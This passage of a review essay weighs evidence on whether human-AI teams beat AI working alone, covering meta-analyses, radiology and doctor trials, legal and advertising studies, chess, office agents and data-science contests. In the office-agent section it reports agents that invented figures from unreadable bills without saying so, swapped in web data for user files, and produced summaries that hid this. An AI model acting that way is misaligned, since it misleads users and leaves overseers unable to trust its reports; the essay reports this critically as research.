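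Researchers could avoid the bias by using one set of cases to identify whether the human or the AI is better, and another to compare the better one with the team. An organisation deciding whether to remove the human can compare the team directly with the AI, without choosing the comparison based on the scores. The −0.53 in the earlier table comes from that comparison, but only in experiments where the AI had scored higher, so luck in the AI's favour still accounts for some of the difference.

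### From the averages to expert work

The results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular team. I², the share of the variation in results that sampling error does not explain, was 97.7% for synergy in 2024 and 93.8% in the update. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated in 2024 that true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1 around the average of −0.23. If those effects follow a bell curve, the team beats its better member in roughly 42% of settings. In a direct count of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy, teams did so in 140, or 44%.

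Many of the people in these experiments were not doing their own jobs. In the 2024 analysis, 164 of the 370 effects came from crowdworkers, and 65 came from experiments with a mock AI. Expertise made no visible difference, since the pooled effect was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. (The supplement attributes 235 effects to experts and seems to have swapped the two labels, but this doesn't matter here because the averages are identical.) In the update, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. That result concerns augmentation, so it doesn't show that professionals improve on an AI working alone.

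People also had little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed how the experiments in the same 74 papers were set up. Participants typically had a single session, with a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

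Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference to synergy, but Berger and colleagues found that the effect may depend on feedback. With explanations but no feedback, teams did clearly worse than their better member (*g* = −0.31). With both, they did somewhat better than that member (*g* = 0.30), though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate is based on only 24 effects. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never see the correct answer can't discover that they were misled.

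None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so something else about those studies could be responsible. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that recorded each answer, and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This would reduce the loss from misuse in Amin and colleagues' model. But someone who only learns to follow the AI more closely can raise the team's score no higher than the AI's. To exceed the AI's score, the person must also learn when to overrule it, which takes quick, reliable feedback that many experts rarely get.

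Most of the 2024 experiments used one-way advice, with no discussion between the person and the AI. Riedl and Weidmann argue that conversation works differently. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In the data on one-way advice, by contrast, people who received the AI's advice did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

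This is an exception to the pattern that teams do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the person, and it suggests that a person can sometimes get better results from a model than it produces by itself. However, the experiments in the 2026 update all used generative AI and still showed an average loss, so conversation doesn't reliably produce synergy. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may already do some of what a person's follow-up questions led it to do, such as checking a first answer, without being asked.

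The referees' most serious objection to the 2024 paper was that average performance leaves out rare errors, which are the main reason to keep people involved in high-stakes work. The referee who raised it also pointed out that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well, and expected teams to beat their better member only rarely as AI improves. The choice of tasks limits what the average shows about work in general, but it matters less for a decision about automation, because organisations are most likely to consider automating the tasks that AI does well.

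In response, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested weighting errors by harm, but they could not do this for the experiments they had already pooled, many of which reported only overall accuracy. Even with fuller reporting, a test of a few dozen cases would almost never include an error that occurs once in a thousand.

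## Experiments with doctors, lawyers and other expert judges

Many participants in the pooled experiments were crowdworkers, and an average over hundreds of experiments can't show where a team's losses come from. Single experiments with professionals are better evidence about experts and about the source of those losses.

### Radiologists with an AI that beat most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), first released as a working paper in 2023, reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray by itself, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained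 on about 224,000 X-rays and estimated the probability of each disease from the image alone.

Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers scored each judgement by how closely it matched the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. The comparison was slightly harder for the AI because, unlike the specialists, it did not have the clinical history.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18% and they spent about 4% longer on each case. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

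The average of roughly zero combines gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their opinions:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. An ideal reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1, but the radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and the AI adds evidence that should multiply the odds of illness by nine. An ideal reasoner would move from 50% to 90%, but a radiologist with these weights would move only to 64%.

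Agarwal and colleagues use the term "automation neglect" for giving too little weight to the AI's prediction. Automation neglect alone can't explain why some readings got worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer. The harm comes from correlation neglect, which means that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment even though both were based on the same image.

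Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray puts the probability at 60%. The AI then puts it at 30%. A radiologist who treats this as a separate piece of evidence would raise the estimate, to 67% with the weights above, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. But if the AI normally gives X-rays with such a shadow much more than 30%, its low figure is evidence against the disease, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

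The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap led radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, where their error rose by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 25.1% of readings, it led them in the right direction without overshooting, and their error fell by 0.095. In the remaining half, they risked overshooting and their error rose by 0.032, so the changes almost exactly cancel across all readings.

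Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, using the example of a cloudy area in the lungs and a cost of $10 per human reading. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. These are the cases where the AI is uncertain, and seeing its predictions on them makes radiologists perform worse. The policy with the fewest costly errors would outperform unassisted radiologists and save $4.90 of their time per patient. If radiologists reasoned ideally, many more cases would go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

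This is a calculation from the experiment's data, and no radiologist has worked under the policy. The calculation also considers only one disease at a time. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer AI would probably be unsure less often and pass fewer cases to radiologists.

### Too little trust and too much

The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the cases passed to them as they read any others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers randomly assigned 259 clinicians either to an AI that always showed its prediction or to one that withheld inaccurate predictions. On cases that the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing its prediction, a drop known as automation bias.

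When the system withheld the wrong prediction, clinicians were right 55% of the time. They had the same information as clinicians without AI but were more likely to leave untreated a patient who needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Clinicians who already used AI in their practice did not show this effect, so experience with AI might remove it.

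The same person can show both automation bias and automation neglect. Radiologists who give the AI's assessment a quarter of the weight they should still move towards it when it is wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports automation neglect in an experiment where the AI gave a recommendation instead of a probability. Being able to tell good advice from bad would help people more than being told to trust the AI more, which would reduce their losses when the AI is right but increase them when it is wrong.

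Experiments may underestimate automation bias, because they often include plenty of AI errors for people to catch. Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, argues that as an AI improves, employees learn that careful checking rarely finds anything, so a firm has to pay them more and more to check carefully (summarised in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*).

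### Doctors with a language model

Unlike CheXpert, which gave radiologists only a number, a language model can explain its answer and respond to objections, which might help doctors use it better. Three randomised trials tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and written cases based on real patients. All three also scored GPT-4 alone.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use ChatGPT in addition to their usual reference sources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

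*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to treat five patients. They received information about the patients in stages, as they would in a hospital.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested 70 doctors on diagnosis with a customised GPT-4. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on both. The AI went first in one group and the doctor went first in the other. The researchers scored the doctors' first answers in the second group to measure how well doctors did without AI.

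| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, 2023 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment, 2023–24 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis with customised AI, 2024–25 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |

The AI alone scored higher than the doctors who used it in every trial, and it had the highest score each time, but its lead over those doctors was clear only in the first trial. None of the trials could detect a small difference between the team and the AI. The AI's scores come from 18, 25 and 30 answers, which the researchers got by running it several times on the same few cases. For the third trial, the table uses the AI score from the detailed results, while the abstract gives 90%.

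The first trial may also exaggerate the AI's advantage. The researchers refined their own prompt over several rounds before testing the AI alone, while the doctors wrote prompts with no training. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* used chat logs from two randomised trials to test whether doctors did badly because they typed in only part of the case. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or asked short questions as if using a search engine. None of these approaches led to higher scores, so having the full case in the chat was apparently not enough. The doctors also had to recognise when the AI's answer was better than theirs.

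Everett and colleagues designed their system to help with this, and their teams came within two to five points of the AI. Doctors who first worked alone raised their score on final diagnoses and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's opinion, and lowered it in 12. But there was no sign in the trial that the doctors added anything to the AI's answers.

More recent software has not clearly produced different results. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports on the ALLIANCE trial, in which 82 doctors at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases. They answered once without help and again after using either ordinary search tools or Prof. Valmed, a certified AI system for diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary tools. The doctors using the AI took 94 seconds per case, compared with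 206 seconds for the others.

A hospital benefits from getting the same accuracy in less than half the time. But Yesil Science gives no score for the AI alone, so it is unclear whether the doctors improved on the AI.

How the AI presents its advice makes some difference. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors in a radiology experiment did better with advice from a language model than without it, but the gains from the model's standard output (5.0 points) and from a list of possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were not individually statistically significant.

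AI advice can also make experts and less experienced doctors perform more alike. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. Before seeing the AI's suggested diagnoses, specialists did significantly better than doctors who had just finished their training. Afterward, the researchers found no significant differences between levels of experience. With only seven doctors at each level and five cases, the study could easily have missed real differences. But if specialists and newly trained doctors do reach the same score with AI, that score probably reflects the AI's ability more than theirs.

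### Choosing a treatment

Andrew Parsons, one of Goh's co-authors on the 2024 trial, argues in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that doctors might still be better than AI at deciding what to do after the diagnosis. Diagnosis is largely pattern recognition, which language models are good at. Treatment involves setting priorities, and two patients with the same disease may need different care.

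In an example from the treatment trial, a doctor finds a two-centimetre nodule in the lung of a patient hospitalized for another reason. If the patient is unlikely to come back, an immediate biopsy may be best. If the hospital can reliably arrange a follow-up, the biopsy can wait. If the patient does not have long to live, repeated scans may be enough. The doctor cannot tell which of these applies from medical knowledge about nodules alone.

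Doctors have not outscored AI in tests so far. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7% on treatment decisions and doctors without AI scored 35.7%, though this difference could be due to chance. Reason magazine reports that in a study published in *Science* in April 2026, OpenAI's o1 model scored 89% when choosing the next steps for five patients, while doctors scored 34%.

That test resembles the earlier one, which also had five cases and in which doctors without AI had a median score of 34.4%. If the cases and scoring were the same, the newer model o1 scored about twice as high on its own as doctors working with GPT-4. Those doctors' tie with GPT-4 alone would then be weak evidence of whether doctors can keep up with current models, since even o1 is now an old model.

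High scores on these tests are weaker evidence about safety. The graders in the GPT-4 treatment trial gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, so a doctor who removed a dangerous suggestion from an AI's plan would gain no points for it. This scoring favours long answers, and when the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of having GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. They also judged that about 7.7% of answers from doctors with GPT-4 and 7.5% from doctors without it could have led to severe harm.

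Parsons's argument is also hard to test with written cases. Whoever writes the case has already decided which facts about the patient matter and included them. In a clinic, the doctor has to find out whether the patient lives alone or is afraid of surgery.

### Legal research and advertising

*The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes two studies of other professions. In one, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared lawyers with four AI products on legal research questions. The lawyers, who could use digital search tools, scored 69%. ChatGPT scored 74%, and three specialised legal products scored between 76% and 78%.

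As Kahn describes it, the study had no group of lawyers working with AI, so it can't show whether a lawyer would improve the AI's work. Chris Kercher, a litigator at Quinn Emanuel, told Kahn that AI now writes the first drafts of the law firm's legal memos and junior lawyers check the facts and citations. Citations are easy to check by looking them up, so a separate checker could help, though that checker might also be software.

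The other study did include a team. Business professors at New York University and Emory University compared beauty product advertisements made by human experts, made by experts and edited by AI, and made by AI alone. The advertisements made by AI alone did best and raised the click-through rate by 19% in an online trial. The AI-edited advertisements did worse than the experts' originals.

This result counts against the idea, weakly supported by the pooled experiments, that teams are generally better at creative work. But the researchers tested the experts and the AI working in only one order. Kahn points out that they could also have asked experts to edit the AI's advertisements, which is closer to what Quinn Emanuel does. The result also depended on what customers knew, since people became almost a third less likely to buy the product when they learned that AI had made the advertisement.

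Kahn also mentions a trial in which doctors with ChatGPT made better diagnoses than either did alone, if ChatGPT gave its opinion first. He does not name the trial. The one by Everett and colleagues fits his description, except that the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and the AI alone scored 87%.

### Calling in a second person

In most of these teams, one person had to settle any disagreement between their own opinion and the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure that avoids this, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

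The researchers took ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, and calculated what would have happened if the same people had worked in this way. The data included dermatologists looking for skin cancer, doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies, and members of the public judging deepfakes, news headlines and online reviews. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

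Berger and colleagues mainly compare the procedure with AI advice, but their averages also allow a rough comparison with the AI alone. In 100 typical cases, the person and the AI were both right in about 56 and both wrong in about 10. Only the AI was right in 21 cases, and only the person was right in 13.

| Who decides | Disputes settled correctly when the AI is right (21 cases) | Disputes settled correctly when the person is right (13 cases) | Total correct out of 100 |
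| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person without AI | 0 | 13 | 69 |
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 7.1 (34%) | 10.4 (80%) | 73.5 |
| Person and AI, with a second person for disputes | 14.9 (71%) | 6.1 (47%) | 77 |
| AI alone | 21 | 0 | 77 |

People mostly kept their original answer after seeing the AI's advice. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected about two thirds of its corrections. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI much more often when it was right.

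On these averages, however, the procedure was no more accurate than the AI alone, even though it used one person for every case and a second for about a third of them. It increased the lead of people with advice in the datasets where they had already beaten the AI, and narrowed the gap in those where they had fallen short. One advantage over full automation is that at least one person independently reaches every final answer, which matters where the law requires a human decision.

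The procedure amounts to a majority vote between two people and an AI. If the three make independent errors, the vote beats the AI alone when

(odds that a person is right)² > odds that the AI is right

If people are right 80% of the time, their odds of being right are 4 to 1. Squaring that gives 16 to 1, so the vote is more accurate than the AI unless the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. If people are right 70% of the time, that threshold falls to about 84%. In one of the ten sets, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. If all their errors were independent, the vote would be right only about 70% of the time.

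These limits are lower in practice because real errors are not independent. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was right only 47% of the time. The procedure beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was, when the second person was one of the more skilled people, but it did slightly worse than AI advice when the second person was one of the less skilled. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors give the first opinion and reserve its best specialists for disputes.

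Keeping the first opinions separate is not enough by itself. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors who formed their own opinion first scored 82%, no better than those who saw the AI's opinion at the start. They still had to decide whether to give up an answer they had already written down. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A system that needs two independent opinions should prevent the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers before giving their own.

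Another way to combine separate opinions is to calculate a joint answer from them. Berger and colleagues cite several studies that found this promising, including a 2025 study of medical diagnosis by Zöller and others. These studies generally use an algorithm that learns from past cases how much weight to give each person and each AI. This method avoids the problem of people stubbornly keeping their first answer, but it needs records of past cases with known outcomes, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

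### Talking with the AI

The best evidence that a team can beat an AI stronger than its human members comes from Riedl and Weidmann, who found that people who chatted with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Their data also include a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 39% of the questions right by itself, well below people alone. It still raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored 32 points higher than Llama alone, but people working with GPT-4o scored only about six points higher than people working with Llama. Copying answers from a model that is usually wrong could not have produced the gain with Llama, so people must have taken something else from the conversation, such as a useful step in the reasoning or a reason to check their own.

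The strongest evidence for this comes from questions that both the person and the AI would probably have got wrong alone. On those, teams scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by following whichever of the two was more likely to be right. Talking with GPT-4o led people to correct a wrong answer on 29% of questions, but to replace a right answer with a wrong one on about 9%.

One-way advice worked very differently in the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, where people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. Nearly all the benefit came from accepting the AI's answer when it was right. People achieved only 21% to 38% of what they would have gained by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

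Some people were much better than others at working with the AI, and they were not always the ones who did best alone. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate people's messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what the AI knew and what it needed to be told. People with higher ratings did better with the AI but did no better alone. This could be a skill that firms can select for or teach. But nobody assigned people to think this way, and a clear message might get a better answer whatever the writer was thinking.

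The result is hard to apply to expert work because the questions were multiple choice and the participants were not chosen for expertise in the subjects. Doctors in the GPT-4 trials could also talk with the AI, and they did no better than it did alone, but many of them made little use of this option. In Everett and colleagues' trial, a third of the doctors who gave their own opinion first wrote nothing to the AI beyond what the procedure required.

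### Information the AI doesn't have

The doctors in those trials also had little information that the AI lacked, because both worked from the same written case. The AI already scored 87% or 92%, which left the doctors little room to improve on its answers.

The radiologists had more to offer because the AI's data didn't include the clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how well an ideal reasoner would do with both the AI's prediction and the estimate of a radiologist who had read the history. They measured accuracy by how reliably a score ranks patients with a disease above those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.85 and the ideal combination scored 0.88. This gain is small enough that ordinary mistakes in using the AI's prediction could cancel it.

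Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, concludes from this in the Wharton discussion that a slightly less accurate AI may make a better partner if it relies on information the person doesn't already have, because the person then has less information to count twice. A hospital that chooses such an AI should still compare the team with the most accurate AI it could run alone, since the team may be less accurate.

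Doctors could also lose the advantage of knowing a patient's clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues say that the AI lacked this history because privacy rules require someone to check medical notes by hand before an AI can learn from them. Language models can already read such notes, as they did in the GPT-4 trials. Doctors' only remaining advantage would then be information that nobody has written down. These experiments could not test that advantage because the doctors never met the patients.

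## Long tasks and open contests

In most of the experiments with doctors and other professionals, a person looked at a finished answer and decided whether to accept it. When work lasts hours or days, the person can also choose the approach, notice halfway through that it isn't working, fetch something the machine can't access, or stop the machine. The machine also has more chances to make an early mistake and build on it. If people can improve a strong AI's work by steering it as well as by giving a second opinion, the benefit should appear on long tasks.

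### Chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play as well as they do or better. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any help, including computers. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs who ran several chess programs on ordinary computers. In the final they beat a team led by the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov. Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the time, did not reach the quarter-finals.

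Without a computer, neither winner would have had much chance against a grandmaster, and anybody could buy the programs they used. Their advantage probably came from how they used the programs, such as comparing several programs' recommendations and choosing which moves to analyze longer. This suggests that people can improve the results of a machine that is much better at the task than they are. But this was one knockout event with short matches, so luck may have played a large part.

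Chess programs have improved so much since then that one running on a phone can now beat the world champion. Correspondence chess gives some indication of whether people can still add anything to a program's play. Players have days to consider each move, and the international federation lets them use programs. Players who could still improve much on their programs' moves should regularly beat those who couldn't, but the great majority of games in recent finals of the federation's world championship ended in draws.

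These draws suggest that whatever people add now seldom changes the outcome, but they don't prove that people add nothing. Chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case no human insight could produce more wins. Every competitor is also a person with a program, so without programs competing alone for comparison, the results can't show when human help stopped adding to a program's strength.

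Chess also suits full automation unusually well because, unlike most office work, it gives the program complete information and has rules that define success.

### Agents on office work

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people with AI agents on 16 office tasks, such as checking attendance records, modelling stock prices and designing a logo. Work of this kind involves finding the right files, reading badly scanned documents and interpreting vague instructions. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford hired 48 freelancers with relevant experience, three for each task, and gave every task to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Software scored the work at several checkpoints.

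The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's, but on tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. OpenHands cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, while the freelancers charged an average of $24.79.

Some failures would be hard to see in the finished work. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it looked for reports on the web instead. That did little harm with public documents, but with a company's private data the agent would have used the wrong figures.

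The study's best-known result about teams is a 68.7% improvement over a person working alone, which is a gain in speed, not quality. Manus had failed at data analysis because it got stuck finding the files. The researchers had a person go through the folders and collect the data, and Manus then produced a correct spreadsheet. The team therefore succeeded where the AI alone had failed, but the researchers had chosen work that the AI had already failed, so the team could not have done worse than the AI alone.

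The person helped by fetching files, which requires no skill in data analysis. An agent that could open the folders itself would not have needed the person. This kind of help can decide the result today, but the next software update could make it unnecessary, so it is weak evidence that expert work needs a human expert.

A person can also help once and then leave. When the researchers gave an agent a description of how people had handled the scanned bills, it copied their method of reading the bills one at a time and got the numbers right. An organisation could reuse such a description on every later batch without anyone present. The same approach failed on the task with the missing files, probably because the agent already had the right method but couldn't carry it out.

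To steer an agent while it works, a person has to know when it has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues used a language model to summarise the agents' actions step by step, hoping that a person could intervene before an agent made up its results. But the agents rarely mentioned departing from their instructions, and the summaries often just repeated those instructions. One summary described an agent as extracting data from five receipts when it was inventing the entries, so a supervisor relying on that summary would have had no reason to step in.

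The freelancers in this study's "human" arm could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter used AI, so the arm included some human-AI teams. Those who used AI for a single step, such as collecting design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than people who used none, while those who relied on it for the whole task were 17.7% slower, mostly because they had to review and debug its work. The slowdown applies to people supervising an AI and is not an argument against full automation, because an AI working alone would not have spent that time. The figure is also based on only about three of the 48 freelancers, and Wang and colleagues note that people who handed over a whole task tended to be less expert at it.

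### Feedback from experts

Commenting on a first attempt takes more expertise than fetching files. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such comments help. The researchers work for Upwork, a freelance marketplace with a commercial interest in showing that AI needs human experts.

The researchers selected 322 real jobs from the site, all simple, clearly specified and fixed-price. Experienced freelancers listed 5 to 20 criteria for each job, such as the number of words in a text or the columns in a spreadsheet. An agent passed only if it met every criterion marked critical or important. When an agent failed, a freelancer usually explained what was wrong under each criterion, and the agent tried again.

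| Model | Passed on first attempt | Passed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that then passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The agents gained 11 to 14 percentage points after experts gave them feedback, but the feedback may not explain the whole gain. The agents also got a second attempt, and a model that fails once may succeed on another try without help. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. To isolate the effect of the feedback, they would have needed to let the agents retry the same jobs without it.

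The feedback also followed the same criteria that determined whether the second attempt passed, so the agent could see exactly where it had lost marks. Reviewers in ordinary firms often have to guess what the client will object to. Even with this more useful feedback, about four out of five retried jobs failed again.

Under a formula from Yi and colleagues, a more expensive method is worth using if the job is worth more than the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. If expert feedback on Claude's work costs an average of $10 per job and raises the chance of success by 11.5 percentage points, it pays for itself on jobs worth more than about $87. If a free second attempt would have produced half of that gain, the threshold doubles to about $174.

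Freelancers had already completed all these jobs and been paid for them, so people working alone might well have outperformed the agents with feedback. The researchers did not score the freelancers' original work, so the study cannot show this. The agents were also basic, with no web access, and all three models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current agent would achieve alone. Feedback could now help less, because a better agent makes fewer mistakes for an expert to find, or more, because it can make better use of the comments.

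### A data-science competition

An expert who directs a project from the start can contribute more than one who comments on the result. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in October 2025 in which 29 teams, with 80 members in total, had ten days to work on 17 prediction problems from six industries. One problem was to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital, and another was to predict which insurance claims were fraudulent. The teams could use any AI tools. After the competition, the researchers gave the same problems to AI systems working without human help.

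The scores depended on rank. If *n* teams submitted a solution to a problem, the team in place *r* received (*n* + 1 − *r*)/*n*, so third place out of 20 received 0.9. A team that skipped a problem received zero. The researchers averaged these scores within each industry and then across the six industries.

The best team scored 0.860. The best AI system was MorphMind, a data-analysis tool running Claude Opus 4.7. It scored 0.510, which would have placed it behind eight of the 29 teams. The coding agent Claude Code, running the same model, scored 0.458. Several models also wrote a program for each problem in a single attempt, and GPT-5.5 scored highest among them, at 0.415.

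MorphMind's ninth place out of 29 makes it look better than it was. The median team scored only 0.156, which suggests many teams skipped most of the problems. MorphMind's average of 0.510 means it typically finished around the middle of the teams that submitted something. The scores also reflect only rank, so they don't show how much more accurate the best team's predictions were.

The best teams clearly beat the AI systems, but they also had far more time. Each agent had ten minutes per problem, or less than three hours for all 17. The teams had ten days and could submit up to 100 solutions per problem, seeing a score each time. Giving the agents ten days would have made the comparison fairer, since they might have found some of the same improvements. The AI systems did have the advantage of using models that did not exist when the teams competed.

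The teams' reports give some idea of what the people contributed. In the hospital problems, several teams compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, which the data alone would not reveal. Others added banking rules about credit risk. Some participants chose a model that had scored slightly lower in their own tests because they suspected the higher-scoring one fit the training data too closely. Many reported that the AI's elaborate suggestions made their predictions worse, and that they did better when they formed their own hypothesis first and had the AI implement it.

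Several teams started with fully autonomous agents but stopped using them. One reported that the agents needed extensive instructions and were expensive to run, and that the team got better solutions when people directed the work and the AI wrote the code. Nobody randomly assigned the teams to different ways of working, so these reports describe only what the teams believed helped.

The researchers designed the problems to reward this kind of knowledge. They created artificial data and placed some of the information needed for good predictions in images, documents and customer records. They checked that standard methods did poorly when applied to the main table alone. The AI systems mostly used those standard methods and made little use of the additional material. The result is good evidence about work where knowledge of the industry matters, but the AI systems would probably have done better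 on data problems picked at random from a company.

Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. The competition had no group working without AI, so its results can support only the claim that teams outperform AI alone, and the strength of that support depends on how much of the teams' lead came from the extra time.

### More collaborators, worse results

A project can also have more people than it can use well. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) tested this with simulated teams in which a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played every member, including the "humans". One simulated person had instructions to focus on data analysis and another to focus on the meaning of the research question. The teams worked on 38 archaeology problems that required finding a pattern in tables of data. They attempted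 each problem three times in each arrangement, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

In the basic version, members shared a workspace and could send messages, but had no set procedure. In the structured version, they first agreed on who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. They also decided which actions required a particular member's approval. The table shows average performance on a scale from 0 to 1.

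| Who works with the AI agent | No set procedure | Agreed roles and approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.71 | – |
| Data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Without a procedure, teams with two collaborators exchanged more messages than teams with one but did worse. In one session, the task was to find the century in which copper use first peaked. The data analyst asked for broader evidence, but the agent did not have to act on the request. It submitted the 9th century BCE, when the correct answer was the 35th. In the structured version, the analyst checked the work before the agent wrote its answer, and the agent redid the calculation.

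Both parts of the procedure seem to matter. With both collaborators present, the team scored 0.69 using shared notes alone, 0.64 using fixed approval rules alone, and 0.76 using the full procedure. The clearest result is the full procedure's gain over the basic three-member team. The agent alone scored 0.71, and the full-procedure team's lead over it is no larger than the uncertainty in each score, so the experiment doesn't establish synergy.

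All the team members were the same model, so apart from their different instructions, the collaborators had no information the agent lacked. The experiment is therefore better evidence about coordination than about the value of a real archaeologist. The result resembles that of the language-model teams that compromised instead of following their expert, although here useful objections were often missing from the final answer.

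Simulated people are also easier to work with than real ones. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should routinely test human-AI teams, and that simulated users could make this affordable. But it recommends simulations only for early screening, with real participants testing a system before it goes into use, because simulations probably understate people's biases, tiredness and emotions. Real collaborators might bring more knowledge than Kotalwar and colleagues' simulated ones, but they would take longer to approve each step.

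### Research tasks at OpenAI

The agents in these trials ran on models that are no longer the best available. More recent figures come from OpenAI, which measures how its own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the agents' performance as still uneven.

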